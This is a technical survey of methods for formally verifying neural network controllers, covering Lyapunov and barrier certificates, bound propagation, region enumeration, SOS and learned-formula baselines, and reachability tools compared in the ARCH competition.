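The function h is zero everywhere. But the verifier bounds each neuron separately, and with the best linear bounds on [−1, 1] it can prove only that h lies between −50 and 50. A network whose weights are all zero computes the same function, and its bounds are exact. Both networks have zero error at every state, so training on individual states can't distinguish between them, but training on the bounds strongly favours the one with zero weights.

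Trained controllers rarely contain such perfect cancellation, but large weights that partly cancel have a similar effect. Certified training adjusts both V and the controller to remove these weights where they loosen the bounds. The times in the table therefore show how quickly α,β-CROWN can verify networks designed for it. An engineer who already has a controller, perhaps from reinforcement learning, can train only V. The controller's bounds may then be much looser, and there may be no V that compensates.

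Certified training may not lead to a proof, even for purpose-built networks. At the end of training, CT-BaB had verified between 94% and 99.9993% of its boxes, depending on the system, and α,β-CROWN had to split the rest further. Shi and colleagues note that the user can continue training if this final step fails, but that success may be impossible with too many state variables.

### Continuous time and products of gradients

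In continuous time, the verifier has to bound V̇ = ∇V · f, which contains the gradient of V. It adds the steps of the gradient calculation to the computation graph and bounds them like any other operation. The difficulty is that the calculation contains many products, and linear functions bound products poorly. If x and y both lie between −r and r, the standard linear lower bounds on xy, called McCormick bounds, are

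xy ≥ −rx − ry − r²  and  xy ≥ rx + ry − r².

At x = y = 0, both are too low by r². The gradient of a network with several layers is a product of one matrix per layer, so looseness in the bounds on each product carries over to the next. Multiplying the gradient by the plant's dynamics then adds one more product for each state variable.

Li and colleagues used this approach in their two-stage training method, which aims for the largest possible region of attraction. They build on a theorem by Vladimir Zubov about functions such as

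W(x) = tanh(a ∫₀^∞ ‖x(t)‖ᵖ dt),

where x(t) is the trajectory that starts at x. If the trajectory never settles at the equilibrium, the integral is infinite and W is 1. If it settles quickly enough, the integral is finite and W is less than 1. The set W < 1 is then exactly the region of attraction. For the earlier example ẋ = −x + x³, taking a = 1 and p = 2 gives W = x²/(2 − x²), which reaches 1 at |x| = 1, the true edge of the region.

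The first stage trains V to behave like W, using states from both inside and outside the current estimate of the region. Random sampling would rarely find states inside it. For the cart-pole, for example, the final region fills less than 1% of the training box. The box grows during training to include the furthest states that converging trajectories reach. The second stage searches for violations and removes them.

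On the pendulum with the stronger motor, the certified region had an average area of 2,946. The box in the CT-BaB experiment had an area of 576, so no method confined to that box could have found a region that large.

The verifier had to prove that V decreases in the band between two levels, c₁ and c₂, and that trajectories with V ≤ c₂ never leave through the sides of the box. When it found a violation near either edge of the band, it narrowed the band and kept every sub-box it had already verified, so it did not have to restart the check for each new level.

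Each of the six two-dimensional benchmarks took three or four seconds to verify, while the cart-pole, with four state variables, took 21 hours. For the six-dimensional planar drone, the verifier took 58 hours to prove only that no trajectory leaves the set V ≤ 0.2. It checked a band 10⁻⁵ wide at the edge of the set, so the result does not show whether the drone settles.

Li and colleagues support the larger regions they report on three six-dimensional systems, including the planar drone, with a strong gradient-based search that found no violations. For a drone with 12 state variables, longer searches often still found violations, and the supporting evidence is over a million simulated trajectories that all converged. Their largest claimed improvement, a region more than 150,000 times larger than the previous best for the planar drone, therefore compares an uncertified region with earlier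 results. In six dimensions, that increase makes the region about seven times as wide in each direction.

An experiment on the cart-pole shows that convergence in simulation does not prove that the Lyapunov conditions hold. After the first stage alone, every sampled trajectory converged, but the gradient-based search found violations in every run. After the second stage, every run passed formal verification.

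### Barrier functions

The same difficulty with gradients arises for control barrier functions, which certify that a system can stay in a safe set. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, consider plants of the form ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, where each input has a lower and an upper limit. With h positive inside the safe set, the condition is that at every state with h(x) ≥ 0, some permitted input u satisfies

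∇h · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −αh(x).

Here α is a constant in the barrier condition, unrelated to the slopes above. The left side is linear in u, so the best input has every component at one of its limits.

Vertovec and colleagues bound ∇h by working back from the last layer, multiplying by one layer's Jacobian at a time. Each product has two McCormick lower bounds, and a weighted average of the two is also a lower bound. They then combine the result with guaranteed bounds on the plant's dynamics. Where the bounds are inconclusive, they split the region into smaller simplices (triangles in two dimensions).

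Previous branch-and-bound methods for neural barrier functions required ReLU networks, whose gradient is constant on each linear piece. The new method also handles smooth activations such as tanh, and verified larger networks than methods based on SMT solvers. The certificate proves that a safe input exists at each state, but it doesn't prove that a particular neural controller chooses one. A safety filter could use the barrier function to override unsafe commands.

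### Bounds that use curvature

A verifier can also bound a function from its value and derivatives at the centre of each box. Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, compare several such bounds. Let m be the centre of a box and v the vector of its half-widths. If K limits how steep a function Φ can be, then everywhere in the box

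Φ(x) ≥ Φ(m) − K‖v‖.

If H limits its curvature, then also

Φ(x) ≥ Φ(m) − |∇Φ(m)| · v − ½H‖v‖²,

where |∇Φ(m)| contains the absolute values of the derivatives. The first bound allows for the steepest possible slope everywhere, while the second uses the actual slope at the centre and allows only for curvature. Halving the box halves the allowance K‖v‖ but quarters the allowance for curvature. A further version also uses the second derivatives at the centre, and its remaining allowance falls by a factor of eight.

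These bounds need reliable values of K and H. Wei and colleagues therefore use Lipschitz networks, whose construction limits how much the output can change when the input changes. They derive formulas for these networks' curvature. With standard constructions, the limit on curvature grows only linearly with the number of layers.

They also prove how many boxes are enough in the worst case to determine the minimum of Φ to within δ. Take K = H = 1, δ = 0.001 and a cube with sides of length 1:

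| State variables | Using slope only | Using curvature |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.6 × 10¹³ | 1.6 × 10⁷ |
| 8 | 4.1 × 10²⁷ | 4.1 × 10¹⁵ |

These figures leave out a constant factor. Curvature helps enormously, but the number of boxes still grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

In practice, the check often finishes much sooner, because large boxes pass wherever the condition holds by a wide margin. With a two-layer V, checking that V decreases took 0.7 seconds for a pendulum, 13 seconds for a cart-pole, 8 minutes for a planar drone and 9.5 hours for a robot arm with eight state variables. Deeper networks took longer, and the cart-pole check took 78 seconds with a four-layer V.

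These proofs allow for bounded disturbances, such as a varying external torque on the pendulum. A constantly disturbed system can't settle at the equilibrium, so the certificate shows that it ends up nearby. For the pendulum, the certified region covered 72% of a box that includes every angle. The motor could hold the pendulum still at any angle, though, because it could produce a torque of 15 and gravity exerts at most 9.81. The 2024 experiment with only an angle sensor limited the motor to a third of the maximum torque from gravity.

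The algorithm can also report success once it has bounded the minimum of Φ to within δ, even if the lower bound is slightly negative. This proves only that Φ ≥ −δ. To prove that V decreases, the user has to require a decrease of more than δ outside the excluded ball.

Restricting the network more tightly makes verification faster. Halving the limit on V's steepness cut the time for the robot arm from 9.5 to 5.1 hours. However, Wei and colleagues warn that part of such a gain can be illusory. A flatter V also falls more slowly, so the same δ is a larger error relative to the quantity being checked.

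### Where branch-and-bound runs out

Branch-and-bound splits the state space only where necessary, but the number of boxes still grows exponentially with dimension, as it does for a grid. For the eight-dimensional lidar drone, α,β-CROWN processed 2.7 billion boxes in 0.8 hours, or nearly a million per second. A uniform grid with that many boxes would have only about 15 intervals per axis. At the same resolution, a system with 12 state variables would need about 130 trillion boxes, which would take more than four years to process at that speed.

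The bounds also get looser as a graph gets longer. As with the integer encoding, a wider estimated range for a neuron's input loosens the bounds on its output, which widens the estimated ranges for later neurons. Smaller boxes reduce these errors, but the verifier then has to process more boxes.

Better bounds help modestly. In 2025, the α,β-CROWN team added a technique called Clip-and-Verify, which discards parts of boxes that can't contain a violation. The team reports, in a description reproduced by Kaulen and colleagues, that it cuts both the problem size and the total running time by more than half for neural Lyapunov functions. But at 15 pieces per axis, each additional state variable still multiplies the number of boxes by 15. Shi and colleagues suggest splitting on neuron activity as well as on the state during training, which might avoid some of this growth.

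## Direct comparisons of certification methods on the same systems

Most results so far come from researchers who tested their own method on their own systems, but a few studies also ran rival tools. The most recent of these is by Yarbrough and colleagues. Their program, Hyperlyve (November 2026), avoids having to bound the certificate V and the plant together, which is one of the main difficulties of branch-and-bound.

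### Listing the regions of a ReLU certificate

A ReLU network divides the state space into flat-sided regions and is affine on each one. Hyperlyve lists every region and then checks each one separately. To find the regions, it starts from one and crosses each of its sides into a neighboring region, where at least one neuron has switched on or off, and repeats this until it finds no new regions. For a deep network, it works layer by layer. It can subdivide each region from one layer independently of the others, so many processor cores can share the work.

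Within a region, the checks are simpler than for the whole network:

- **Positivity.** A linear function takes its lowest value at a corner of the region, so it is enough to evaluate V at the corners.
- **Decrease.** The gradient of V is a constant vector g, so V̇ = g · f(x), and only the plant is nonlinear. Hyperlyve bounds this expression with linear functions and splits the region where the bounds are inconclusive.

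The Ahmadi–Krstic–Parrilo system, ẋ = −x + xy, ẏ = −y, has no polynomial Lyapunov function for the whole plane. But on the box where x and y lie between −10 and 10, the four-neuron network V = |x| + 10|y| satisfies the conditions. Its regions are the four quadrants. In the first quadrant, the corners other than the origin have V = 10, 100 and 110, and the gradient is (1, 10), so

V̇ = −x + xy − 10y.

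On this quadrant, xy ≤ 10x and xy ≤ 10y, and a weighted average of these bounds gives xy ≤ ½x + 9.5y. Therefore V̇ ≤ −½x − ½y, which is negative except at the origin. The other quadrants are no harder to check.

The equilibrium must be at a corner, because a function can't have a strict minimum where it is linear. Yarbrough and colleagues ensure this by fixing the first layer's biases at zero. Since V̇ is zero at the equilibrium, they also exclude from the proof all states whose coordinates are all smaller than 10⁻⁶ in absolute value.

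They argue that V only has to fall strictly inside each region. A trajectory on which V stayed constant would have to run along the creases between regions, and a smooth system can't turn the corners. With four or more states, this argument has a gap, because a crease can be wide enough for a trajectory to circle within it. For example, suppose that V = d + |c| near d = 1, and that the system there is

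ȧ = −b,  ḃ = a,  ċ = −c,  ḋ = −(a² + b² − 1)² − (d − 1)².

V strictly decreases wherever c ≠ 0, but the trajectory with a² + b² = 1, c = 0 and d = 1 circles forever. The program itself avoids this problem because its bounds on V̇ cover the edges of each region as well as the inside.

### Where the worst-case difficulty comes from

Yarbrough and colleagues prove that checking whether V is positive is co-NP-complete, and so is checking whether it decreases, even if V is already known to be positive. Checking positivity would be quick given all the corners, but the number of regions can grow exponentially. Even for a network with one hidden layer, counting the regions is #P-complete, which is at least as hard as any problem in NP.

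Checking that V decreases can be hard because of the plant alone. Deciding whether a quadratic function is ever nonnegative on a region with flat sides is NP-complete. If the gradient of V on that region is (1, …, 1), the plant's equations can be chosen so that V̇ is any given quadratic function. The check can therefore be hard even on a single region, so listing regions faster can't remove this difficulty.

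Completeness also requires every invalid candidate to have a counterexample that can be checked quickly. This holds for quadratic dynamics, but with higher powers or sines, the violating states may have no short exact description. The hardness result doesn't depend on having such counterexamples.

### Hyperlyve against other tools

The other tools were Fossil, the two-stage method of Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), and the tool presented in *LyZNet* (2024), which trains V on Zubov's equation and checks it with dReal. The table gives total times in seconds, including training, with a one-hour limit. The small box for the Ahmadi–Krstic–Parrilo system is the one given above, and the wide box allows |x| up to 100.

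| System | States | Fossil | LyZNet | Two-stage method | Hyperlyve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmadi–Krstic–Parrilo, small box | 2 | 12 | 225 | 410 | 8.3 |
| Ahmadi–Krstic–Parrilo, wide box | 2 | timeout | 175 | timeout | 19 |
| Pendulum, neural controller | 2 | 703 | 318 | 595 | 11 |
| Lorenz system | 3 | timeout | 251 | 425 | 43 |
| Two-link arm, neural controller | 4 | timeout | timeout | error | 3,194 |
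| Epidemic model | 3 | 2.6 | 150 | – | 7.0 |
| Epidemic model | 5 | 112 | – | – | 10 |
| Epidemic model | 7 | 642 | – | – | 13 |
| Epidemic model | 10 | timeout | – | – | 77 |

On the epidemic models, Fossil timed out with eight or more states, and Yarbrough and colleagues stopped trying LyZNet after it timed out with four states. The two-stage method can't handle these models because their equilibrium is at a corner of the domain. The reported times are averages over successful runs only, and Fossil failed in one of its five runs with seven states.

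The result for the arm is the most impressive because its controller has four layers of 64 tanh neurons and no other tool certified it. But certification took 53 minutes, close to the time limit, and the certificate covers only angles and velocities up to π/8 in size.

Yarbrough and colleagues chose the systems, and only two of the 13 they tested have a neural controller. The other 11 all have simple certificates. For the small box, V = x² + 26y² gives

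−V̇ = ½x²(2 − y)² + 2y² + ½y²(100 − x²).

This is a sum-of-squares proof with the multiplier ½y², and it holds whenever |x| ≤ 10. Replacing 26 with 2,501 gives a similar proof for the wide box, on which Fossil and the two-stage method timed out.

The Lorenz system is famous for chaos, but the parameters in this test make it stable. A quadratic function proves this from every starting state: V = x²/10 + y² + z² gives

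V̇ = −2x² + 3xy − 2y² − (16/3)z².

In the epidemic model, each state is the infected share of one group, so no state is negative. If the linear part of the model is stable, some positively weighted sum of the states is a Lyapunov function, because the nonlinear terms only slow the spread. A single ReLU neuron can represent this sum. The ten-state result is therefore weak evidence of how Hyperlyve would perform on a ten-state robot.

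The study has no SOS baseline, which is a serious omission because all 11 systems without a neural controller are polynomial. An SOS solver might well have been the fastest tool on many of them.

The tools' networks also differed in size. Fossil used one layer of at most ten neurons, LyZNet up to two layers of 30, the two-stage method two layers of 40 or 64, and Hyperlyve two or three layers of between 8 and 24. Yarbrough and colleagues reasonably based the other tools' network sizes on similar systems in the original papers, but the times therefore reflect differences in networks and training as well as in checking. The hardware differed too, as the two-stage method had a data-centre GPU in addition to the 64-core processor that Hyperlyve used.

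LyZNet and the two-stage method certify a region of attraction, whereas Hyperlyve and Fossil prove that the Lyapunov conditions hold on a given box. Trajectories can leave this box, which Yarbrough and colleagues describe as a larger certified volume. For example, the Ahmadi–Krstic–Parrilo trajectory from (10, 10) travels far outside the small box before it returns. The largest sublevel set of |x| + 10|y| inside that box covers only 5% of it.

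They also credit Hyperlyve with excluding a much smaller area around the equilibrium, 10⁻⁶ compared with about 10⁻² for LyZNet. But LyZNet uses a quadratic Lyapunov function to prove convergence near the equilibrium, so its guarantee covers the excluded area as well.

### The same certificates in different verifiers

A second experiment is a better test of checking speed because every tool checked the same networks and excluded the same area around the equilibrium. Yarbrough and colleagues gave the certificates from Hyperlyve's training loop to α,β-CROWN and a newer verifier, Vibecheck, both running on a GPU.

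| Valid certificate for | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | Hyperlyve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 14.7 s | 6.9 s | 6.5 s |
| Lorenz system | 32.7 s | 8.4 s | 11.7 s |
| Two-link arm | timeout | timeout | 143 s |
| Epidemic model, 6 states | 21.8 s | timeout | 3.4 s |
| Epidemic models, 7 to 10 states | timeout | timeout | 3.2–3.3 s |

Listing the regions was clearly helpful on the harder problems. However, the certificates came from a training loop built around Hyperlyve, and α,β-CROWN can be far faster on networks trained to have tight bounds. The experiment shows that Hyperlyve is better at checking this kind of certificate, but it doesn't show that an engineer who can choose the certificate should prefer Hyperlyve.

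Speed on invalid candidates also matters, because a training loop checks many of them. Early in training, each of the three verifiers found a first violation in about two seconds. For a nearly valid candidate on the arm, Hyperlyve took 13 seconds, α,β-CROWN took 53 minutes, and Vibecheck timed out. Hyperlyve can also return a violation from every faulty region. In one early round on the Lorenz system, it found 221 violations in 12 seconds.

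Hyperlyve's speed advantage in listing regions varies by network. On one of the ACAS Xu networks, it took 8 seconds, compared with 350 and 1,212 seconds for two other programs, so the headline 150-fold speedup is relative to the slower one. On some small networks, one of the other programs was faster. On a network with 6.4 million regions in eight dimensions, only Hyperlyve finished within an hour, in just under 16 minutes.

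### Physics-informed Lyapunov functions against SOS

Liu, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Physics-Informed Neural Network Lyapunov Functions*, compared SOS programming with the method behind LyZNet. A physics-informed network is one trained to satisfy a differential equation. Here the equation is Zubov's, one form of which is

∇W · f = −αω(x)(1 − W),

where ω is a chosen function that is positive away from the equilibrium and α is a positive constant. As in the two-stage method, W is below 1 exactly on the region of attraction. For ẋ = −x + x³, for example, ω = x² and α = 2 give W = x², whose rate of change is −2x²(1 − x²).

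Training reduces the mismatch between the two sides of the equation at 300,000 random states. Unlike training on the Lyapunov inequalities, this can use a box larger than the region of attraction, because the equation also determines W outside the region. The trained network only approximates W, so dReal has to prove that the network's output decreases along trajectories wherever it lies between two levels c₁ and c₂. Below c₁, the proof uses a quadratic function V₀ = xᵀPx instead, as in the earlier repair for excluded balls. This requires a level c such that V₀ decreases throughout the set V₀ ≤ c, except at the equilibrium, and a proof that this set contains every state where the network's output is at most c₁.

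If the set W ≤ c₂ also does not touch the edge of the box, it lies within the region of attraction. With a perfect solution, c₂ could approach 1, but the certified values were between 0.64 and 0.90.

When checking V₀, Liu and colleagues avoid the spurious counterexamples that dReal usually returns near the equilibrium. They split the dynamics into a linear part Ax and a remainder with Jacobian D(x), and choose P so that AᵀP + PA = −I. They then only need to prove that 2‖P D(x)‖ is less than 1 by a small margin. Because D(x) is zero at the equilibrium, the inequality holds there by a wide margin, which removes the cause of the spurious counterexamples.

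They tried this on an inverted pendulum with a linear controller, a system many papers had used to compare certified regions. The only nonzero entry of D is cos θ − 1, whose absolute value is at most 2, so 2‖P D(x)‖ is at most 0.975. dReal proved within a millisecond that the pendulum is stable from every starting state, so this system is again a poor test for such comparisons.

The main comparison used SOS polynomials of degree six and networks with two layers of 30 tanh neurons. The percentages are shares of the true region of attraction.

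| System | SOS | Neural | Training | dReal check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator, mild nonlinearity | 94.2% | 95.6% | 494 s | 973 s |
| Van der Pol oscillator, strong nonlinearity | 70.9% | 85.1% | 502 s | 442 s |
| Two-machine power system | 18.5% | 82.5% | 473 s | 3,375 s |

The oscillator is the fairer test because it is polynomial. The neural method's advantage on it was negligible in the milder case and substantial in the other. The power system contains sines, which Liu and colleagues replaced with a Taylor expansion so they could use SOS. Raising the degree of the SOS polynomial didn't seem to help, but treating the sine and cosine as extra states would have avoided the approximation. The 18.5% therefore applies to one way of using SOS on this system.

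They give no times for SOS, so the results don't show how much extra computation the larger regions required. A "no violation" answer from dReal is a proof, but they report no comparable check of the SOS certificates. None of the systems has a neural controller.

On a larger system, with ten states, the neural function certified a smaller region than a quadratic one, whose region was already the best possible ellipsoid. For a network of ten coupled Van der Pol oscillators (20 states), they trained a small certificate for each oscillator and then verified that the coupling didn't break the guarantee. Training took 7.6 hours and verification 12.9 hours on a 2020 laptop. This approach works because each oscillator interacts only weakly with a few others. A single neural controller that reads all 20 states would usually remove that structure.

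### Models that propose a formula

A generative model can instead propose V as an explicit formula for another program to check. In *Global Lyapunov functions*, Alfarano, Charton and Hayat (2024) trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, to translate a system's equations into a Lyapunov function.

Training requires many solved examples, so they mostly chose V first and built a system around it. Take V = x² + y², whose gradient is (2x, 2y). Multiply the two entries of the gradient by squares, here x² and 1, and reverse their signs, which gives (−2x³, −2y). Then add a vector at right angles to the gradient, such as x(2y, −2x). The result is the system

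ẋ = −2x³ + 2xy,  ẏ = −2y − 2x²,

for which V̇ = −4x⁴ − 4y². The added terms cancel in V̇ but make V harder to guess from the equations.

The SOS baseline was findlyap, a Python version of a routine in the SOSTOOLS toolbox. The test systems were random, excluding those whose linear part showed they were unstable. The table gives the percentage of systems for which each method found a global Lyapunov function.

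| Test systems | findlyap | Fossil | LyZNet | Best transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial, 2–3 states | 1.1% | 0.9% | 4.3% | 11.8% |
| Polynomial, 2–5 states | 0.7% | 0.3% | 2.1% | 10.1% |
| Not polynomial, 2–3 states | – | 1.0% | 3.5% | 12.7% |

Many of the remaining systems may be unstable, so nobody knows the highest possible score. The transformer took about 14 seconds per system, including the time to check up to 50 guesses. findlyap took 935 seconds on average, with a limit of 40 minutes, but this average includes all its unsuccessful searches. The description of findlyap gives no maximum degree for V. Fossil and LyZNet are designed to find certificates on bounded regions, so testing for global certificates put them at a disadvantage.

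The transformer solved 84% of 1,500 systems that SOSTOOLS had solved, so it did not cover every case that SOS can handle. It did rediscover a non-polynomial Lyapunov function for the Ahmadi–Krstic–Parrilo system.

Alfarano and colleagues accepted a polynomial certificate if a numerical SOS solver confirmed it, without the exact or padded checks needed to turn the solver's output into a proof. They then rechecked the certificates with dReal on a ball around the origin, allowing two hours per system. dReal confirmed 92% of the certificates, rejected 2% and timed out on the rest. For the non-polynomial systems, the main reported score of 12.7% relies on a numerical search for violations, and dReal confirmed only 8.3%.

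Their definition also allows V̇ to be zero away from the equilibrium, so a function that meets it proves that trajectories stay close to the equilibrium but not that they converge to it. LaSalle's invariance principle can often prove convergence, since it shows that trajectories approach the largest invariant set on which V̇ is zero. *Symbolic Reduction for Formal Synthesis of Global Lyapunov Functions* (2025) discusses this principle while extending logic and linear-programming solvers to global Lyapunov functions.

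### A later test with a stronger SOS baseline

In *SLyM* (Fu, Li and You, 2026), a small language model proposes only the terms of V, such as x², xy and xeˣ. A convex program then finds their coefficients from about 2,000 sampled states. If all 50 proposals fail, a local search adds, removes or swaps terms.

They gave every method 300 seconds per system on the same machine and judged all candidates with the same checks. SOSTOOLS could use polynomial degrees 2, 4 and 6. The 600 synthetic systems came from the same three families as the 2024 study, and another 109 came from the control literature. The table shows how many systems each method solved.

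| Method | Polynomial (400) | Not polynomial (200) | Literature (109) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLyM | 218 | 108 | 92 |
| SOSTOOLS | 174 | – | 68 |
| findlyap | 92 | – | 51 |
| 2024 transformer | 81 | 60 | 41 |
| ANLC (a neural method) | 43 | 34 | 63 |
| Fossil | 23 | 49 | 50 |
| LyZNet | 9 | 19 | 44 |

SOSTOOLS solved more than twice as many polynomial systems as the transformer, taking at most three seconds on each, which reverses the 2024 ranking of SOS and the transformer. It also solved nearly twice as many as findlyap, suggesting that the 2024 baseline understated what SOS could do. The two studies' percentages aren't directly comparable because Fu and colleagues check candidates on a bounded set, whereas the 2024 study required global functions.

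SLyM outperformed SOSTOOLS on both groups that included systems SOSTOOLS can handle. The synthetic test favours SLyM, which was trained on systems generated in a similar way, although Fu and colleagues removed any test system that appeared in the training data. The literature examples are a better test because they weren't used in training, but SOSTOOLS can't handle the non-polynomial ones, which count as failures.

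Much of the gain came from using an optimiser to fit the coefficients. When Fu and colleagues kept the terms of the 2024 transformer's formulas but refitted the coefficients, the number of synthetic systems solved rose from 141 to 263. Of these, 176 were polynomial systems, about as many as SOSTOOLS solved.

The acceptance test combined interval and SMT checks with dense sampling and a numerical search for violations. An accepted candidate may therefore lack a complete proof, and the results don't distinguish the candidates that have one. *A constrained symbolic regression approach for Lyapunov function discovery* (Mitrai and Tang, 2026) builds the check into the search. Its branch-and-bound algorithm works through possible formulas, tests each candidate on the whole domain as soon as it appears, and stops at the first valid one.

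None of these formula-finding studies tested a neural controller. A short formula for V makes the certificate easier to read, but verifying the certificate would still require accounting for every neuron in the controller.

### The methods side by side

The table below combines these comparisons with the experiments in earlier sections. The times come from different machines and problems, so only very large differences are meaningful. The largest systems are often unusually easy to verify, or the proof applies to a simplified plant.

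α,β-CROWN can handle any plant written as a graph of supported elementary operations, which for Li and colleagues includes learned models. Integer programming, by contrast, needs either a piecewise-linear plant or a ReLU network that approximates the plant. *Learning Lyapunov Functions for Hybrid Systems* (Chen, Fazlyab and colleagues, 2020) analyses a piecewise-linear plant with a ReLU controller.

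| Method | Admissible plants | Largest dimension shown | Typical time | Nature of the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOS without a network | Polynomial, or recast as polynomial | 32 with V given; 24 when searching for V, with approximate dynamics | Seconds for small systems; 97 minutes for 24 states | Global or regional; a proof only after a rigorous check of the solver's output |
| Semidefinite programs with a network in the loop | Linear or polynomial, or recast as polynomial | 50 for a linear plant; 3 for a nonlinear one | Under a minute for most linear plants | Global or regional, up to solver error |
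| Logic solvers | Polynomial for Z3; also sines and exponentials for dReal | 10 directly; 20 by splitting up the system | Seconds to an hour; 13 hours for 20 states | Proof, often excluding a ball around the equilibrium |
| Integer programming | Piecewise linear | 12, with an approximate plant | Minutes for 6 states; 66 hours for 12 | Regional, for the piecewise-linear model, up to solver error |
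| Bound propagation | Any graph of supported operations | 8 | Seconds for 2 to 4 states; 0.8 hours or more for 8 | Regional, usually excluding a small set around the equilibrium; floating-point arithmetic |
| Region enumeration | Smooth, with a ReLU certificate | 10 without a neural controller; 4 with one | Seconds to minutes; 53 minutes for the arm | Conditions hold on a box, except within 10⁻⁶ of the equilibrium; floating-point arithmetic |
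| Proposed formulas | Polynomials and common elementary functions | 5 in the synthetic tests | About 10 seconds | Depends on the check, which is sometimes only numerical |

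## Reachable sets over a finite time, and the yearly competition on them

Reachability tools prove safety without a Lyapunov function. For each control period in turn, they compute a set that contains every state the closed loop can reach, and check that the set contains no unsafe state.

Most neural controllers are digital, so they read the state at fixed intervals and hold the input constant in between. A tool therefore passes the current set of states through the network to find the possible inputs, then passes states and inputs through the plant's differential equation for one control period, and repeats. Both steps add some error to the enclosure, and how quickly the errors build up depends largely on how the tool represents sets.

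### Boxes and the wrapping effect

The simplest enclosure is a box, with one interval for each state variable. Interval arithmetic on boxes is very fast, but a box can't represent relations between the variables.

Suppose a system rotates the plane by 45 degrees at each step, and the starting set is the square where x and y lie between −1 and 1. After one step the square stands on a corner, and the smallest axis-aligned box around it reaches √2 in each direction. The tool then rotates this box instead of the true square, so the next box reaches 2. After eight steps the true square is back where it started, but the box reaches 16 in each direction and has 256 times the area. This growth is called the wrapping effect.

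Smaller steps make the box grow more. A rotation by an angle φ of up to 90 degrees multiplies the box's width by cos φ + sin φ, so a full turn in one-degree steps makes the box about 480 times as wide. As the steps shrink, the factor for a full turn approaches e^(2π), or about 535. The system is linear and never moves a state further from the origin, so all of this growth comes from using boxes.

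Li and colleagues use α,β-CROWN to compute one-step bounds that are also boxes, so using each one as the next starting set also causes wrapping. Reach-SDP, which is based on semidefinite programming, can use other shapes.

### Zonotopes and the link between state and input

A zonotope is a set of the form

{c + Gβ : every entry of β lies between −1 and 1},

where c is the centre and the columns of G are called generators. The square above has c = 0 and the identity matrix as G. A linear map x ↦ Ax + b turns the zonotope into another one, with centre Ac + b and generators AG, and this is exact. Eight rotations by 45 degrees bring G back to the identity, so the square doesn't grow at all.

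Neurons aren't linear, so they need an approximation. On the interval [−1, 2], ReLU(x) lies between the parallel lines (2/3)x and (2/3)(x + 1). A tool can therefore write it as

(2/3)x + 1/3 + (1/3)β′,

where β′ is a new unknown between −1 and 1. This overestimates the output's range but keeps the link between output and input.

The link matters because a controller's job is to counteract the state. The loop x⁺ = 1.5x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which the sector bounds failed to prove stable, halves the state at each step. Suppose that |x| ≤ r. A tool could compute the network's output range exactly, from −r to r, and still get a poor result by treating the output as unrelated to x. It would find only that |x⁺| ≤ 2.5r, and after ten steps its bound would be more than 9,500r, although the true set has shrunk to about r/1,000. With zonotopes, the result is

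x⁺ = ½x + (r/4)(β₂ − β₁),

so |x⁺| ≤ r and the bound never grows.

*Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* (Trapiello, Combastel and Zolghadri, 2023) presents a method designed to preserve these links between the network and the plant over many steps. Polynomial zonotopes also allow products of the entries of β, so the set can have curved edges. *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues, 2022) reports that its version was significantly faster than rival tools on all but two benchmarks. The comparison used only published results, for which the rival tools' developers had chosen the settings.

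Zonotopes still allow some wrapping. A controller with two layers of 64 tanh neurons can add 128 generators in every control period, so tools regularly save memory by replacing many small generators with a few that enclose them, often in a box.

### Taylor models and the plant's differential equation

A Taylor model consists of a polynomial in the starting state and an interval that contains the remaining error. Take the system ẋ = −x + x³, with a starting state x₀ between 0.4 and 0.6 and a time step of 0.1. Expanding in time gives

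x(0.1) = x₀ + 0.1(−x₀ + x₀³) + R,

where R is 0.005 times the value of ẍ at some moment during the step. The state stays between 0.36 and 0.6, where ẍ lies between −0.04 and 0.2, so R lies between −0.0002 and 0.001. The polynomial records how the final state depends on the starting state, and only the small term R loses that information.

At the next step, the tool substitutes this result into a new expansion, which carries R along and adds another remainder. With several state variables, the remainders form a box, so wrapping affects them too. Kochdumper and colleagues identified rapid growth of the remainder as the main weakness of POLAR and Verisig 2.0, two tools based on Taylor models.

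Raising the degree of a Taylor expansion usually reduces the remainder, but not if the set is too wide. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, illustrate this with 1/(1 + 25x²). This function is smooth for every real x but infinite at the complex numbers ±0.2i, so its Taylor series around zero converges only for |x| < 0.2. On [−1, 1], the degree-ten Taylor enclosure was 30 million times wider than the true range, and higher degrees made it wider still. A Chebyshev expansion, which approximates the function across the whole interval instead of around one point, gave an enclosure 1.3 times as wide as the true range.

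Controllers that blend two modes with a sigmoid have the same problem. If the sigmoid is σ(x/τ), the nearest complex singularity is πτ from the switching point, so a sharper switch limits Taylor expansions to narrower sets. Xie and Alanwar report that changing the expansion turned some "unknown" results into proofs. Their proofs apply to a discretised plant, and extending them to continuous time requires another error bound at each step.

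### The ARCH competition

The ARCH workshop (Applied Verification for Continuous and Hybrid Systems) runs a yearly competition with a category for neural network controllers. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe the eighth edition of this category, in which four tools attempted 12 benchmarks:

- CORA uses polynomial zonotopes.
- CROWN-Reach, from the University of Illinois, combines linear bounds on the network with Taylor models for the plant.
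- JuliaReach uses zonotopes for the network and Taylor models for the plant.
- immrax uses intervals and other flat-sided sets.

None of the tools uses sum-of-squares or semidefinite programming. The table gives the time in seconds that three of them took to prove each property. A dash means the report lists no result.

| Benchmark | States | Horizon | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
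| Single pendulum | 2 | 1 s | 4.1 | 0.6 | 4.1 |
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 5 s | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Cart with a rotating weight, ReLU controller | 4 | 20 s | 9.0 | 2.9 | 66 |
| Unicycle | 4 | 10 s | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 |
| Attitude control | 6 | 3 s | 5.2 | 3.2 | 7.2 |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | 4 | 1 s | unknown | 67 | 825 |
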